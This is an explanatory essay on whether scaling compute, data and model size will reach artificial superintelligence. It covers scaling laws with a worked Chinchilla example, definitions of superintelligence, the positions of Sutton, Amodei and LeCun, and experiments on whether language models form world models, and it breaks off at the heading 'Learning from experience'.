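# Is Scaling the Route to Artificial Superintelligence? The Case for New Methods and the Problems Too Large for Human Committees

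## What scaling, architecture and superintelligence mean here

Artificial superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that would outperform people, and on stricter definitions whole organisations, at nearly every intellectual task. For the past decade, developers have improved AI mainly by scaling, which means making models larger, training them on more data or using more computation ("compute") while keeping the basic method the same. Researchers disagree about whether more scaling will lead to superintelligence or whether someone has to find a different method first. Some people also claim that certain problems are too large for any committee, government or research field to settle, and that these problems need a kind of AI other than a single very large model.

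Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system roughly on a par with a human being, depend heavily on the dispute about scaling. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, call it "arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting". People who think incremental improvements to current designs will be enough expect AGI between the late 2020s and the early 2030s. Those who believe a few targeted inventions are missing expect it between the mid-2030s and the 2040s, and those who see fundamental limits in the current approach expect it in the 2050s or later. A forecast of superintelligence usually starts from one of these dates and adds a guess about how long it will take to get there from AGI. The guesses that Sarma and colleagues record range from weeks or months to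 a decade or more.

### How developers make a model and how people use it

The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections. Each connection has an adjustable strength, called a weight. The arrangement of the units, called the architecture, determines how information can flow through the network. Most leading models use an architecture called the transformer, which is characterized by an "attention" mechanism that picks out which pieces of the input matter most for interpreting the rest. The network's knowledge and abilities depend on its weights, which are set during training.

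Training begins with pretraining. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures and sound. The network predicts these examples, and an algorithm adjusts its weights to reduce the errors. This process takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and produces a model that has broad knowledge but isn't tailored to a particular task.

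Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. Developers set the model tasks, reward good outputs and penalise bad ones, using either human judgements or, in mathematics and programming, automatic checks of whether the answer is right. Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, describes the procedure in Dwarkesh Patel's November 2025 podcast interview *Ilya Sutskever*. The model receives a problem and takes thousands or even hundreds of thousands of steps towards a solution. A grader scores the solution, and that one score is the training signal for every step. The model learns nothing until the solution is complete, so long tasks use a lot of compute for little learning.

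A model stops learning when its training ends. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study from June 2026 that has since been revised, describes the trained model as having frozen parameters, meaning that its weights stay fixed while people use it. A model can pick things up within a conversation, because everything said so far is part of its input, and software can store notes for it to look up later. But when a lawyer corrects a model's mistake, the correction doesn't change the model's weights. Developers do release updated versions, but current models are still weak at continual learning, which means gaining lasting skills from use.

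A model can perform better without any change to its weights if developers let it use more compute on each task. This extra computation is called test-time compute, and the model usually uses it to write out intermediate steps before answering, known as a "chain of thought". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until it is ground and stays dry until it is drowned. A model that answered immediately gave "a sugar cube". A reasoning model considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared them with the clues, and chose the coffee bean. Developers also give models software tools, such as a web browser, a memory or a program for running code. A model set to pursue a task over many steps with such tools is called an agent.

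### Four things to scale

Scaling was first applied to pretraining. Genewein and colleagues report that compute for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the last decade. The idea of scaling gained credibility because a model's error falls in a regular way as such inputs grow, a relation known as the "scaling laws". Genewein and colleagues also write that over the past year the later stages of training, including reinforcement learning, have begun to match and overtake pretraining in their use of compute. In Patel's interview *Dario Amodei*, from February 2026, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, said that reinforcement learning was scaling in the same way as pretraining. He said that each doubling of training time improved performance on a wide range of tasks by about the same amount.

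The third quantity is test-time compute, which developers can use in two ways. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) distinguishes compute that improves a model's answers for outside users from compute that a laboratory uses to run models within a larger training programme. Better answers for users require extra compute for every hard question, but a laboratory can train its next model on the results of its internal runs, so the gain may last.

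The fourth is the number of agents. A developer can run a thousand or a million copies of one model and divide the work among them. Genewein and colleagues point out that this doesn't make any single copy more intelligent, though it might be enough to staff large organisations of digital workers that are collectively far more capable.

### Three readings of "scaling is enough"

In the narrow sense, "scaling is enough" means that scaling up today's recipe, with the same transformer architecture, training stages and frozen weights, will produce superintelligence. Few experts appear to believe this. Genewein and colleagues report a "relatively broad consensus" that the present recipe will not reach even AGI. Sutskever told Patel that he did not think a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything.

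A looser reading keeps today's approach but lets researchers add to it. This is roughly what the optimists in Sarma and colleagues' review believe. Genewein and colleagues call such additions "evolutions", and their examples include much longer or unlimited context, working memory, continual learning and training agents to make decisions in interactive settings. They reserve the term "paradigm shift" for completely new architectures or ways of optimising a network. The distinction is unclear, though. Among the evolutions they also discuss newer architectures that would drop the transformer's form of attention, and continual learning could mean that weights are no longer frozen. World models, meaning internal representations of how an environment works that a system can use to predict the results of its actions, appear in both categories. If a system without the transformer or frozen weights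 still counts as today's approach, the claim that today's approach is enough becomes very hard to refute.

A common measure of AI progress further blurs the line between scaling and new methods. Forecasters often track "effective compute", which adjusts raw compute for better algorithms. Genewein and colleagues estimate its growth by multiplying three yearly factors: 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for higher spending and 3 for algorithms that reach the same performance with less calculation. This gives 11.25, which they round down to ten. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about 45 per cent of that growth. A chart of effective compute therefore counts much algorithmic progress as scale, although by their account most of that progress comes from many small changes rather than inventions as significant as the transformer.

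The widest reading is only that some general method of turning compute into ability will reach superintelligence, whether or not it resembles a present-day model. Its best-known source is "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, which observes that general methods able to exploit more compute keep beating methods that rely on rules of thumb written by people. In theory the claim is nearly trivial. Mathematicians have defined an ideal agent, AIXI, that weighs every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, favours the simpler ones, and plans against all of them at once. No computer can run AIXI, but some algorithms approximate it and are guaranteed to improve with more compute. Genewein and colleagues add that brute-force versions need very rapidly growing compute for linear gains in intelligence. In practice, the compute needed for each gain matters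 most, and it depends on the method. Sutskever raised the same difficulty from the practical side when he told Patel that if somebody finds a whole other way of training models, it becomes "a little bit ambiguous" whether to call the result scaling.

Sutton and Amodei disagree about large language models, but neither rejects scaling compute. Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*, from September 2025, carries the headline that Sutton thinks these models are a dead end. Five months later Amodei put the chance of "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90 per cent, and expected to get there by scaling them. He described his own view, which he first wrote down in 2017 as "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", as basically the same as that of Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson". He lists raw compute, the quantity and breadth of the data, training time, an objective that can keep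 scaling, and some engineering for numerical stability as what matters, and thinks clever new techniques matter little. Sutton objects that language models rely on human knowledge, and he expects systems that learn from their own experience to scale better and overtake them.

So both men accept the widest reading but disagree about the looser one. Sutton thinks that starting from human knowledge and adding the scalable method later has always turned out badly in practice. Amodei thinks reinforcement learning on top of pretraining will generalise once the tasks are varied enough, as pretraining did once developers moved from narrow collections of text to a broad range of internet text. He grants that models need trillions of words where a person needs far fewer, and guesses that this "probably doesn't matter". The disagreement concerns the learning method, the procedure by which a model acquires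 its abilities. It does not obviously concern architecture, since a transformer that kept learning from experience would answer much of Sutton's complaint, although Patel sums up Sutton's position as a need for "some new architecture".

### How high the bar for superintelligence stands

Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" for a system about as capable as the median person on most cognitive tasks. They expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many things, because current models already exceed people in many respects. They use "ASI", artificial superintelligence, for a system that is superhuman at virtually everything people do or care about. This excludes AlphaGo, which only plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which only predicts the shapes of proteins.

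Unusually, the definition compares an ASI with large groups of experts. The ASI must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, and it should be about ten times faster. Taken literally, this means doing better in about a year than experts do in at least 200,000 person-years. The experts may use only the technology and culture of 2010. This restriction, though it looks arbitrary, keeps the standard from rising as people get better AI. Without it, the experts could, in the extreme case, spend their ten years building a superintelligence and let it solve the problem.

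Most other definitions compare a system with one person. Sarma and colleagues collect several, and the table lists three of them alongside Genewein and colleagues' two definitions.

| Term | Human comparison | What the system must do |
|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | A typical worker | Carry out most professions at least as well |
| Cognitive equivalence | A well-educated adult | Match the adult's range and skill across ten cognitive domains |
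| Top-human-expert-dominating AI | The best professional in each field | Match or beat that person at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| AGI, in Genewein and colleagues | The median person | Match that person on most cognitive tasks |
| ASI, in Genewein and colleagues | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts over ten years | Outperform the group at virtually all tasks, and faster |

The gap between the last row and the others is large. Many people would call a system superintelligent if it matched human experts in every field without surpassing any of them, since no individual has such breadth. Genewein and colleagues accept that it arguably would be, in a sense, but place it between their definitions of AGI and ASI.

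The limits of human groups affect whether scaling gets to superintelligence only if the yardstick is a group rather than a single person. They then help determine how capable a system must be to qualify. Ten thousand people do not accomplish ten thousand times what one person can, and how much they accomplish depends on how well they divide the work, pass on what they know and reach agreement. Genewein and colleagues use an idealised group as their yardstick, the best that humanity could hypothetically assemble, at whatever size works best, down to one outstanding individual. Actual committees fall short of that. A system might therefore settle questions that have defeated every real human institution and still not meet the definition. This matters for the claim that some problems are too large for human groups, because that claim is about real institutions.

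The group bar also changes what scaling has to deliver. Genewein and colleagues allow a single ASI to consist of millions of interacting copies. They find it hard to deny that running millions or billions of copies of a human-level system, each at many times human speed, would amount to the step from AGI to ASI, even if no individual copy became more intelligent. The outcome would then depend on whether the copies can organise themselves better than people do. One clear advantage is that copies could share what they know very quickly, whereas members of human organisations exchange information slowly and need layers of management to cope. But human groups also benefit from the differences between their members, and Genewein and colleagues leave open whether near-identical models can get the same benefit.

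## The case that scaling leads to superintelligence

The case for scaling started as an observation about the history of AI. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) saw the same pattern repeat over seventy years of research. Researchers built their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helped at first. Then computation became cheaper, and a simpler program that used much more of it did better. The program that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search through possible moves, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. The same happened in Go about twenty years later, when programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of phonemes and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks displaced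 hand-designed ways of finding edges and shapes.

Sutton's explanation rests largely on the price of computation, which falls exponentially but too slowly to make much difference within most research projects. Adding human knowledge is therefore often the quickest way to improve a single project's results. Over a longer period it holds back progress, because the hand-built parts complicate the method and make it harder to run at scale. Sutton names two kinds of method that seem to keep improving with more computation: search, which tries out possibilities, and learning, which adjusts a program using data or experience.

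In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) measured how much language models improve with more compute. They trained transformers of very different sizes, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network, mainly its weights), on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. A token is a word or a piece of one. For each model they recorded the loss, a measure of its error in predicting the next token. The loss followed a power law, which means that each doubling of an input, such as parameters or compute, cut it by a constant percentage. Doubling the number of parameters lowered the loss by about 5 per cent, as long as neither data nor compute held the model back. Ten times more compute, divided well between size and data, lowered it by about 11 per cent. Changing the ratio of the network's width to its depth fortyfold changed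 the loss by only a few per cent.

A few months later OpenAI announced GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as its predecessor. It could pick up a new task from a few examples in its input, although nobody had designed it to. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern took this as support for an old minority view in the field. According to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, first published in May 2020, simple neural units and simple learning algorithms produce intelligence when they learn from diverse experience at a large enough scale.

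Gwern also offers a speculative mechanism. A network can predict the sums in a small collection of text by memorising them, which is the easiest thing to learn. Text from the whole internet contains too many sums to memorise, so a network that keeps reducing its error will eventually do better by learning to add. The same pressure to reduce error should produce more general abilities as the data become richer and the networks larger. Two years later, in *scaling hypothesis revisited*, Gwern wrote that the scaling curves "have not bent".

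### The formula and a worked example

Kaplan and colleagues had concluded that a developer with ten times more compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times more data. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind trained over 400 models and found that size and data should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2 each. They traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustments that training makes to the weights. Developers lower it during a training run, and Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every model. As a result, measurements from the middle of a long run looked worse than those from a short run with a schedule matched to its length would have. Hoffmann and colleagues argued that this understated how well models do when they train on less data, and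 that it contributed to the conclusion that size should grow faster than data.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by building Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which was four times as large but was trained on far less text. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, it scored 67.5 per cent, more than seven points above Gopher. Developers could evidently use these laws to plan a better model before paying to train it.

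The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to their results is:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that even a perfect predictor would have, since nobody can foresee every next word. A/N^a is the extra error from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra error from limited training. The constants A and B set how large these errors are, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. Hoffmann and colleagues' published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

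Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D calculations, or 5.9 × 10^23 for Chinchilla. A model with ten times the parameters and ten times the data would need a hundred times as many. The table gives the error for both models, first with the published constants and then with a later correction.

| | Chinchilla | Ten times the parameters and data |
|---|---|---|
| Error from limited size, published constants | 0.08 | 0.04 |
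| Error from limited training, published constants | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Reducible error, published constants | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Reducible error, corrected constants | 0.16 | 0.07 |

A hundredfold increase in compute thus halves the part of the error that developers can reduce. The total loss falls much less, from 1.94 to 1.81, because most of it is the fixed amount E. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, so a loss of 1.94 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14 per cent, and 1.81 to about 16 per cent. A perfect predictor would reach 18 per cent. Scaling brings regular gains, but each further halving of the reducible error requires roughly another hundredfold increase in compute.

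The corrected constants come from *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), which recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours of a published graph and refitted the formula. The original fitting program had stopped too early, as a lead author on the 2022 paper confirmed, and rounding b from 0.2849 to 0.28 had made the fit even worse. The corrected values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658. With these values, even less of the error is reducible, but a hundredfold increase in compute removes more than half of the reducible part.

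The correction also fixes an inconsistency. The original constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, but Hoffmann and colleagues had trained Chinchilla with 20, which is close to what the new constants give. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that this ratio barely changes as compute grows because the two exponents are nearly equal. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the ratio is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. Developers often train a smaller model on much more text because it will be cheaper to run.

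The formula is less reliable for long-range forecasts. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to models of up to about 16 billion parameters, so both columns of the table are extrapolations. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that such a formula did poorly at predicting the loss of larger models from smaller ones, and that its predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened. The advice about balancing size and data is better supported than any specific prediction for a model trained with a hundred times more compute.

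### From prediction error to ability

A superintelligence needs general ability as well as skill at predicting the next word, so the case for scaling depends on a second claim, that lower loss brings more general ability. Kaplan and colleagues left this question for later research. They compared the smooth fall in loss to economic growth, whose smooth total doesn't show which inventions produced it.

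A model with a lower loss can still do worse on some exams. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on all 19 kinds of text in a standard collection, including mathematics, but scored lower on the exams in college mathematics (32 per cent against 37), econometrics, formal logic and moral scenarios. The gaps were five points or less, so some of them may be due to chance. A real difference is also possible, because the loss is an average over all tokens, and few of them require formal logic to predict.

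Believers in scaling argue that predicting text well enough eventually requires understanding what the text is about. *Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023) sets out this argument in a debate between an invented believer and an invented sceptic. The believer says that a model can't predict the next paragraph of a book on evolution without some grasp of evolution, and that the most efficient summary of a physics textbook is the physics. He also points to a network trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Researchers could reconstruct the state of the board from the network's internal workings, although its training included neither the rules nor a description of the board. Patel concluded that a model which removed all the reducible error would be able to automate most intellectual work. He gave a 70 per cent chance that scaling, combined with better algorithms and hardware,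 would lead to AGI by 2040.

Genewein and colleagues offer some theoretical support for this view. They note that pretraining can be viewed as a limited, computable version of the prediction that AIXI, a theoretical ideal agent, performs perfectly. Such an approximation improves with scale, and the next step towards a general agent would be to add planning. They infer that today's approach, extended by continual learning and world models, might reach superintelligence without meeting a fundamental theoretical barrier. But they call these arguments "neither complete nor conclusive", and even with a guarantee about what happens in the limit, we would not know how far away that limit is.

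The LessWrong essay *larger language models may disappoint you* accepts that the loss will keep falling but doubts that reasoning will come with it. It expects larger models to get better at writing text that sounds like abstract reasoning, and expects little to come of that. This forecast has aged badly. Among the achievements of current systems, Genewein and colleagues list a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes problem, from the mathematics of fluids, can blow up in finite time. They also list the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. But reinforcement learning, long reasoning and software tools contributed to these models' abilities alongside additional pretraining, so the essay may have been right about pretraining but wrong about what language models would become able to do.

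Patel's believer had expected reinforcement learning to take over from pretraining. Once a model solves a hard problem one time in a hundred, he argued, developers can reward that success and raise the rate to ten in a hundred and then to ninety. Pretraining only has to make the model good enough to succeed occasionally. On this argument, the Hoffmann formula describes only the first stage of training, so the slow gains it predicts are less of a worry.

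### What the heads of AI laboratories expect

Dario Amodei co-wrote the paper by Kaplan and colleagues while at OpenAI. Now head of Anthropic, he is still the clearest defender of scaling among the laboratories' leaders, and he bases his forecast of "a country of geniuses" directly on it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is at least as confident about the results. According to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026), he said that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe and would discover new science. That report, from early December, doesn't make clear how much of this he attributes to scale.

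A few days earlier, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they want safeguards in place before each step up. The proposal presupposes that developers will be able to raise a system's intelligence step by step and stop where they choose. Someone who expected ability to increase fairly regularly with resources would talk this way.

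Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, objects to the idea that intelligence comes in amounts. He cites Altman's essay "Three Observations" as one of the plainest statements of this idea, and replies that nobody has justified the assumption. The objection counts against phrases such as "ten times smarter", which have no agreed meaning. It is weaker against the case for scaling, which doesn't need a single scale of intelligence as long as systems keep improving at enough different tasks. Genewein and colleagues, who include DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, draw on a definition based on performance across many tasks, which Legg proposed with Marcus Hutter. Under this definition, intelligence is an agent's average performance over all computable tasks, with more weight on the simpler ones.

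All these forecasters have a financial interest in being believed. They also know about unreleased models and unpublished research, so their confidence is some evidence, but outsiders can't check what it is based on.

### Tenfold growth a year

If each gain requires many times the compute of the previous one, the case for scaling depends on how fast compute grows. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows roughly tenfold a year, but the evidence for the three factors behind that figure (hardware, spending and algorithms) varies in strength. Computation per dollar has improved about 1.5-fold a year for six decades. Spending has grown 2.5-fold a year for only about ten years, and that growth could end whenever investors lose patience.

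The factor for algorithms is the hardest to interpret. It measures how fast the compute needed to repeat an old result falls, such as matching the accuracy of AlexNet, a network that recognised images unusually well in 2012. That compute has fallen about threefold a year. Genewein and colleagues also cite a newer estimate of sixfold, which would bring the total to more than twentyfold a year. But counting these savings as additional compute assumes that they help just as much with results nobody has reached yet.

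Tenfold annual growth would make effective compute a thousand times larger in three years and ten billion times larger in ten. Developers could then run ten billion AI systems for every one they can run today, which is more than the number of people alive. Genewein and colleagues also calculate that if investment stopped growing, better hardware and algorithms would still cut the cost of a given task by at least a factor of four each year. At that rate, a job that needs a billion dollars of compute today would cost about a quarter of a million in six years and just under a thousand dollars in ten.

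At this growth rate, the hundredfold increase that halves the reducible error in the worked example would take roughly two years, and each further halving another two, for as long as data, money and energy hold out. People who believe in scaling accept the formula's diminishing returns but expect the inputs to grow fast enough to make up for them.

How much ability would grow as a result is much less certain. If each equal step in ability takes ten times more effective compute than the one before, tenfold annual growth in compute yields one step a year. If ability rises in proportion to compute, it also grows tenfold a year. Genewein and colleagues think either outcome, or anything in between, is possible.

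### The argument from copies

Scaling might also lead to superintelligence through many copies of one system. Genewein and colleagues argue that if developers reach AGI, with or without new methods, millions of fast copies might together be superintelligent even if no single copy is.

By their own definition, a superintelligence must achieve more in about a year than twenty thousand experts could in ten. As a rough calculation, twenty thousand copies of an AI, each working ten times as fast as a person, would put in as much labour in one year as those experts would in ten. A million copies would put in fifty times as much. If running costs fall fourfold a year, then after ten years a developer could run about a million copies for the price of one today.

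However, the same amount of labour needn't give the same results. The human group consists of experts, whereas Genewein and colleagues define AGI by the median person, and a million people of median ability would not obviously discover what twenty thousand physicists could. They would presumably reply that software generalists can easily be turned into specialists. Developers could give one copy the equivalent of many lifetimes of practice in physics and then duplicate it, memory included, whereas human physicists must each be trained separately over many years.

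Copies could also pool what they learn faster than people can, for instance by averaging the adjustments to their weights, and their numbers could change quickly. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up the historical pace of improvement in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training that many people takes years, but a company with artificial researchers could multiply them by 18 within hours if it took the compute from other work, or within weeks if it had to install new machines.

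Some of the work wouldn't speed up at all, because cell cultures take time to grow and factories take time to build, however many researchers there are. A million copies might also cooperate poorly, and only measurements of agent collectives can settle whether they would. And the argument starts from AGI, which by most accounts today's methods won't reach on their own. Still, the argument considerably reduces what scaling has to achieve. Developers would need a system about as good as a person and enough compute to run many copies of it, rather than a single system that surpasses a whole research field.

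### The objection from brute force

Genewein and colleagues also state a simpler argument for scaling and then criticise it. Learning is a search through possible models of the world, and planning is a search through possible futures. More compute allows more search, so it should bring more intelligence. They object that brute-force search fails in virtually every non-toy domain, including chess. A chess position typically offers about thirty legal moves, so looking one move further ahead multiplies the work by thirty. A thousand times more compute allows the program to look only about two moves further, one for each side. The large gains have come from better search methods, which use rules of thumb to skip hopeless moves or estimate who is winning so that the program can stop early.

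This is closer to Sutton's position than it seems, even though his first example is the victory of massive search in chess. The 1997 program could not search to the end of the game either, and had to judge the positions where it stopped. Sutton also agrees that a program needs good approximations, but he insists that the search for them "should be by our methods, not by us". Go programs learned to estimate who was winning by playing against themselves, so people used compute to make the search more efficient. This is an example of better searching, as Genewein and colleagues say, and also of what Sutton recommends.

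Despite the objection, the bitter lesson is still good advice to look for methods that use compute to find their own shortcuts. It doesn't establish that pretraining a transformer will keep working as such a method until it reaches superintelligence, and Sutton himself thinks language models are not such a method. People still have to invent the methods. A 2026 essay at Econlib argues that human insight has moved from writing knowledge into programs to shaping how they learn, and that more scaling alone is unlikely to produce superintelligence. One reader replied that better general learning algorithms don't refute Sutton at all. That seems right, but it also means that the lesson can be true even if scaling current methods falls short of superintelligence.

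Sutton's examples also share an easy and reliable way to tell better results from worse. A game of chess or Go ends in a result, and a researcher can compare the output of a speech recogniser with what the speaker said. Programs could use compute to find good shortcuts in these fields because they had this signal. Genewein and colleagues list the lack of such a signal for general, superhuman ability among the possible bottlenecks, and call it the evaluation problem. Mathematics and programming have automatic checks, so the record that Sutton describes is a reasonable guide there. It is a much weaker guide to a field such as public policy, where the results of a decision may take decades to appear and people disagree about which results are good.

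## The case that new methods are needed

Most critics of scaling accept that it has worked and will keep improving models for a while. They think today's models lack something that more of the same training won't supply, but they disagree about what. Candidates include a model of the physical world, experience of acting in it, the human ability to learn from little data, and the ability to form new concepts. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the publication Transformer, follows several critics who have left large laboratories to build what they think is missing. According to the article, there is little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon, and the doubts are closer to a hunch that such a crude strategy can't produce superintelligence.

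### Predicting in an abstract space

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who spent 12 years as Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks language models are useful but learn from the wrong material. At a conference in July 2026, he argued that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). He wants machines to have a world model. The idea goes back at least to 1943, when the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that the mind carries a small model of reality and of its own possible actions.

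LeCun's design for a world model, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), predicts a compressed description of the next frame of a video. A more obvious design would predict the frame itself, just as a language model predicts the next word. AMI Labs, the company LeCun founded after leaving Meta, objects that much of what a camera records is unpredictable. A language model can assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary, but no network can predict the position of every leaf on a tree, and one that tries wastes effort on details that don't matter.

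Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), including LeCun, built a small and fairly simple version in *LeWorldModel*. An encoder turns each video frame into a short list of numbers. A predictor takes this list and an action, such as a movement of a robot arm, and predicts the list for the next frame. Training compares the prediction with the encoder's actual list for that frame and adjusts both networks to reduce the difference. Because the model doesn't have to redraw the frame, the encoder can drop whatever doesn't help prediction.

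Used alone, this training goes wrong. The easiest way to make every prediction correct is for the encoder to give the same list for every frame, which makes the description useless. Researchers call this collapse. Maes and colleagues prevent it by adding a second term to the error that training reduces:

L = ‖ẑ − z‖² + λR

Here z is the encoder's description of the next frame and ẑ is the predicted one, so the first term is the squared distance between them. R measures how far a batch of descriptions departs from a bell-shaped cloud that spreads equally in all directions, and λ, set to 0.1, is its weight. Identical descriptions make R large, so collapse no longer minimizes the loss. An earlier method of the same kind needed seven terms and was hard to tune.

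To plan, the system encodes the current camera view and a picture of the goal. It generates random sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, and keeps those that end closest to the goal. It then generates new sequences similar to the best ones and repeats the process. The robot carries out only the first few actions before the system encodes a new camera view and plans again, because prediction errors add up with every predicted step. LeWorldModel has 15 million parameters and trains on a single graphics chip in a few hours. It plans up to 48 times faster than world models built on a large pretrained vision network, although its tasks are simple, such as pushing a block into position.

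Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, tried the idea at a much larger scale at Meta. They trained a billion-parameter encoder on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid patches of each clip and had the network predict a description of the hidden parts. Then they froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. They tested the result on robot arms in two laboratories that had contributed no training data, and compared it with Octo, a model that imitates recorded robot movements.

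| Task | V-JEPA 2 success rate | Octo success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

Each figure averages ten attempts in each laboratory, so the percentages are rough, but the lead over Octo is large. Assran and colleagues also compared their system with Cosmos, which plans by generating video. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action, against 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2, and never managed to pick up and place an object. This supports LeCun's narrower claim that a robot plans better with abstract descriptions than with pixels. Longer plans remain difficult, and the researchers had to supply pictures of the intermediate stages for the pick-and-place tasks. They also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked.

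These results also complicate the comparison with a child. A four-year-old has been awake for roughly 16,000 hours. V-JEPA 2 learned from about sixty times as much video and still failed to grasp a box three times out of four. Watching more video evidently doesn't close the gap by itself. Children also learn by handling things, while the system had only those 62 hours of robot data to learn what actions do.

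Despite its name, JEPA is mainly a change of learning method. The encoders and predictors in both systems are transformers, and they also benefit from scale. Using more video, a larger network, longer training and higher resolution, Assran and colleagues raised the encoder's average accuracy on six recognition tests by four percentage points. They also joined the encoder to a language model, which could then answer questions about videos. LeCun's proposal could therefore become part of today's systems as easily as it could replace them.

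Investors have given Yann LeCun money to test his approach. His company, AMI Labs, announced in its *Official launch* (2026) that it had raised $1.03 billion. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) put the value of the company, then less than three months old, at $3.5 billion before the investment. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, expects that commercial products could take years, according to heise online's *World model instead of LLM*. World Labs, another world-model company, founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, raised a similar sum. Oliver Cameron, who heads a third, Odyssey, told Transformer that today's general-purpose world models are roughly where language models were with GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3.

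### Whether language models form world models anyway

A separate world model matters less if language models build their own. Whether they do is hard to settle because the term is vague. The Chinese article *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who thinks "world model" has come to stand for everything that current AI lacks, though nobody has agreed on what such a model must represent. Two experiments make the question concrete by using worlds small enough to check.

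One is the Othello experiment that Patel's believer cited, which Kenneth Li and colleagues published in 2022. In Othello, two players place discs on a 64-square board and turn over each other's discs. The researchers trained a small transformer to predict the next move from only the names of the previous moves. After training on millions of randomly generated games, it almost never predicted an illegal move. They then trained a much smaller network, called a probe, to read the state of each square from the transformer's internal activity. The probe was wrong on under 2 per cent of squares, compared with about a quarter when they applied the same method to an untrained transformer.

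A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the transformer might not use it. So the researchers altered the internal activity until the probe's output indicated that a disc had changed colour. The predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, even when the position could not occur in real play. The transformer was therefore using its representation of the board to predict moves.

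In the other experiment, published in 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. The models gave valid directions nearly every time, which would normally suggest they had learned the street map. But their performance fell sharply when the researchers forced detours. With 1 per cent of streets closed, one model's accuracy dropped from nearly 100 per cent to about two-thirds. The researchers also reconstructed the map implied by the models' answers, and found streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist.

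Vafa and colleagues proposed a stricter test of whether a model has a coherent map. Two routes that end at the same junction leave the driver with the same options, so the model should treat them alike from then on. If the routes end at different junctions, the options the model allows should differ at some point. All the street models did poorly on this test. An Othello model trained on randomly generated games did well, but one trained on championship games did not.

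That difference largely reconciles the experiments. Champions avoid bad moves and taxi drivers avoid roundabout routes, so a model trained on their choices seldom sees the alternatives and can predict well with a patchwork of shortcuts. Random games reach many odd positions, where only the real rules keep working. Next-token prediction can thus produce a world model when the data are varied enough, but good predictions alone don't prove that it has. A believer in scaling can ask for broader data, and a critic can answer that human writing resembles the taxi rides, since people mostly record what worked. Neither result applies directly to current models, which are far larger and learn from many kinds of sequence.

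### Learning from experience

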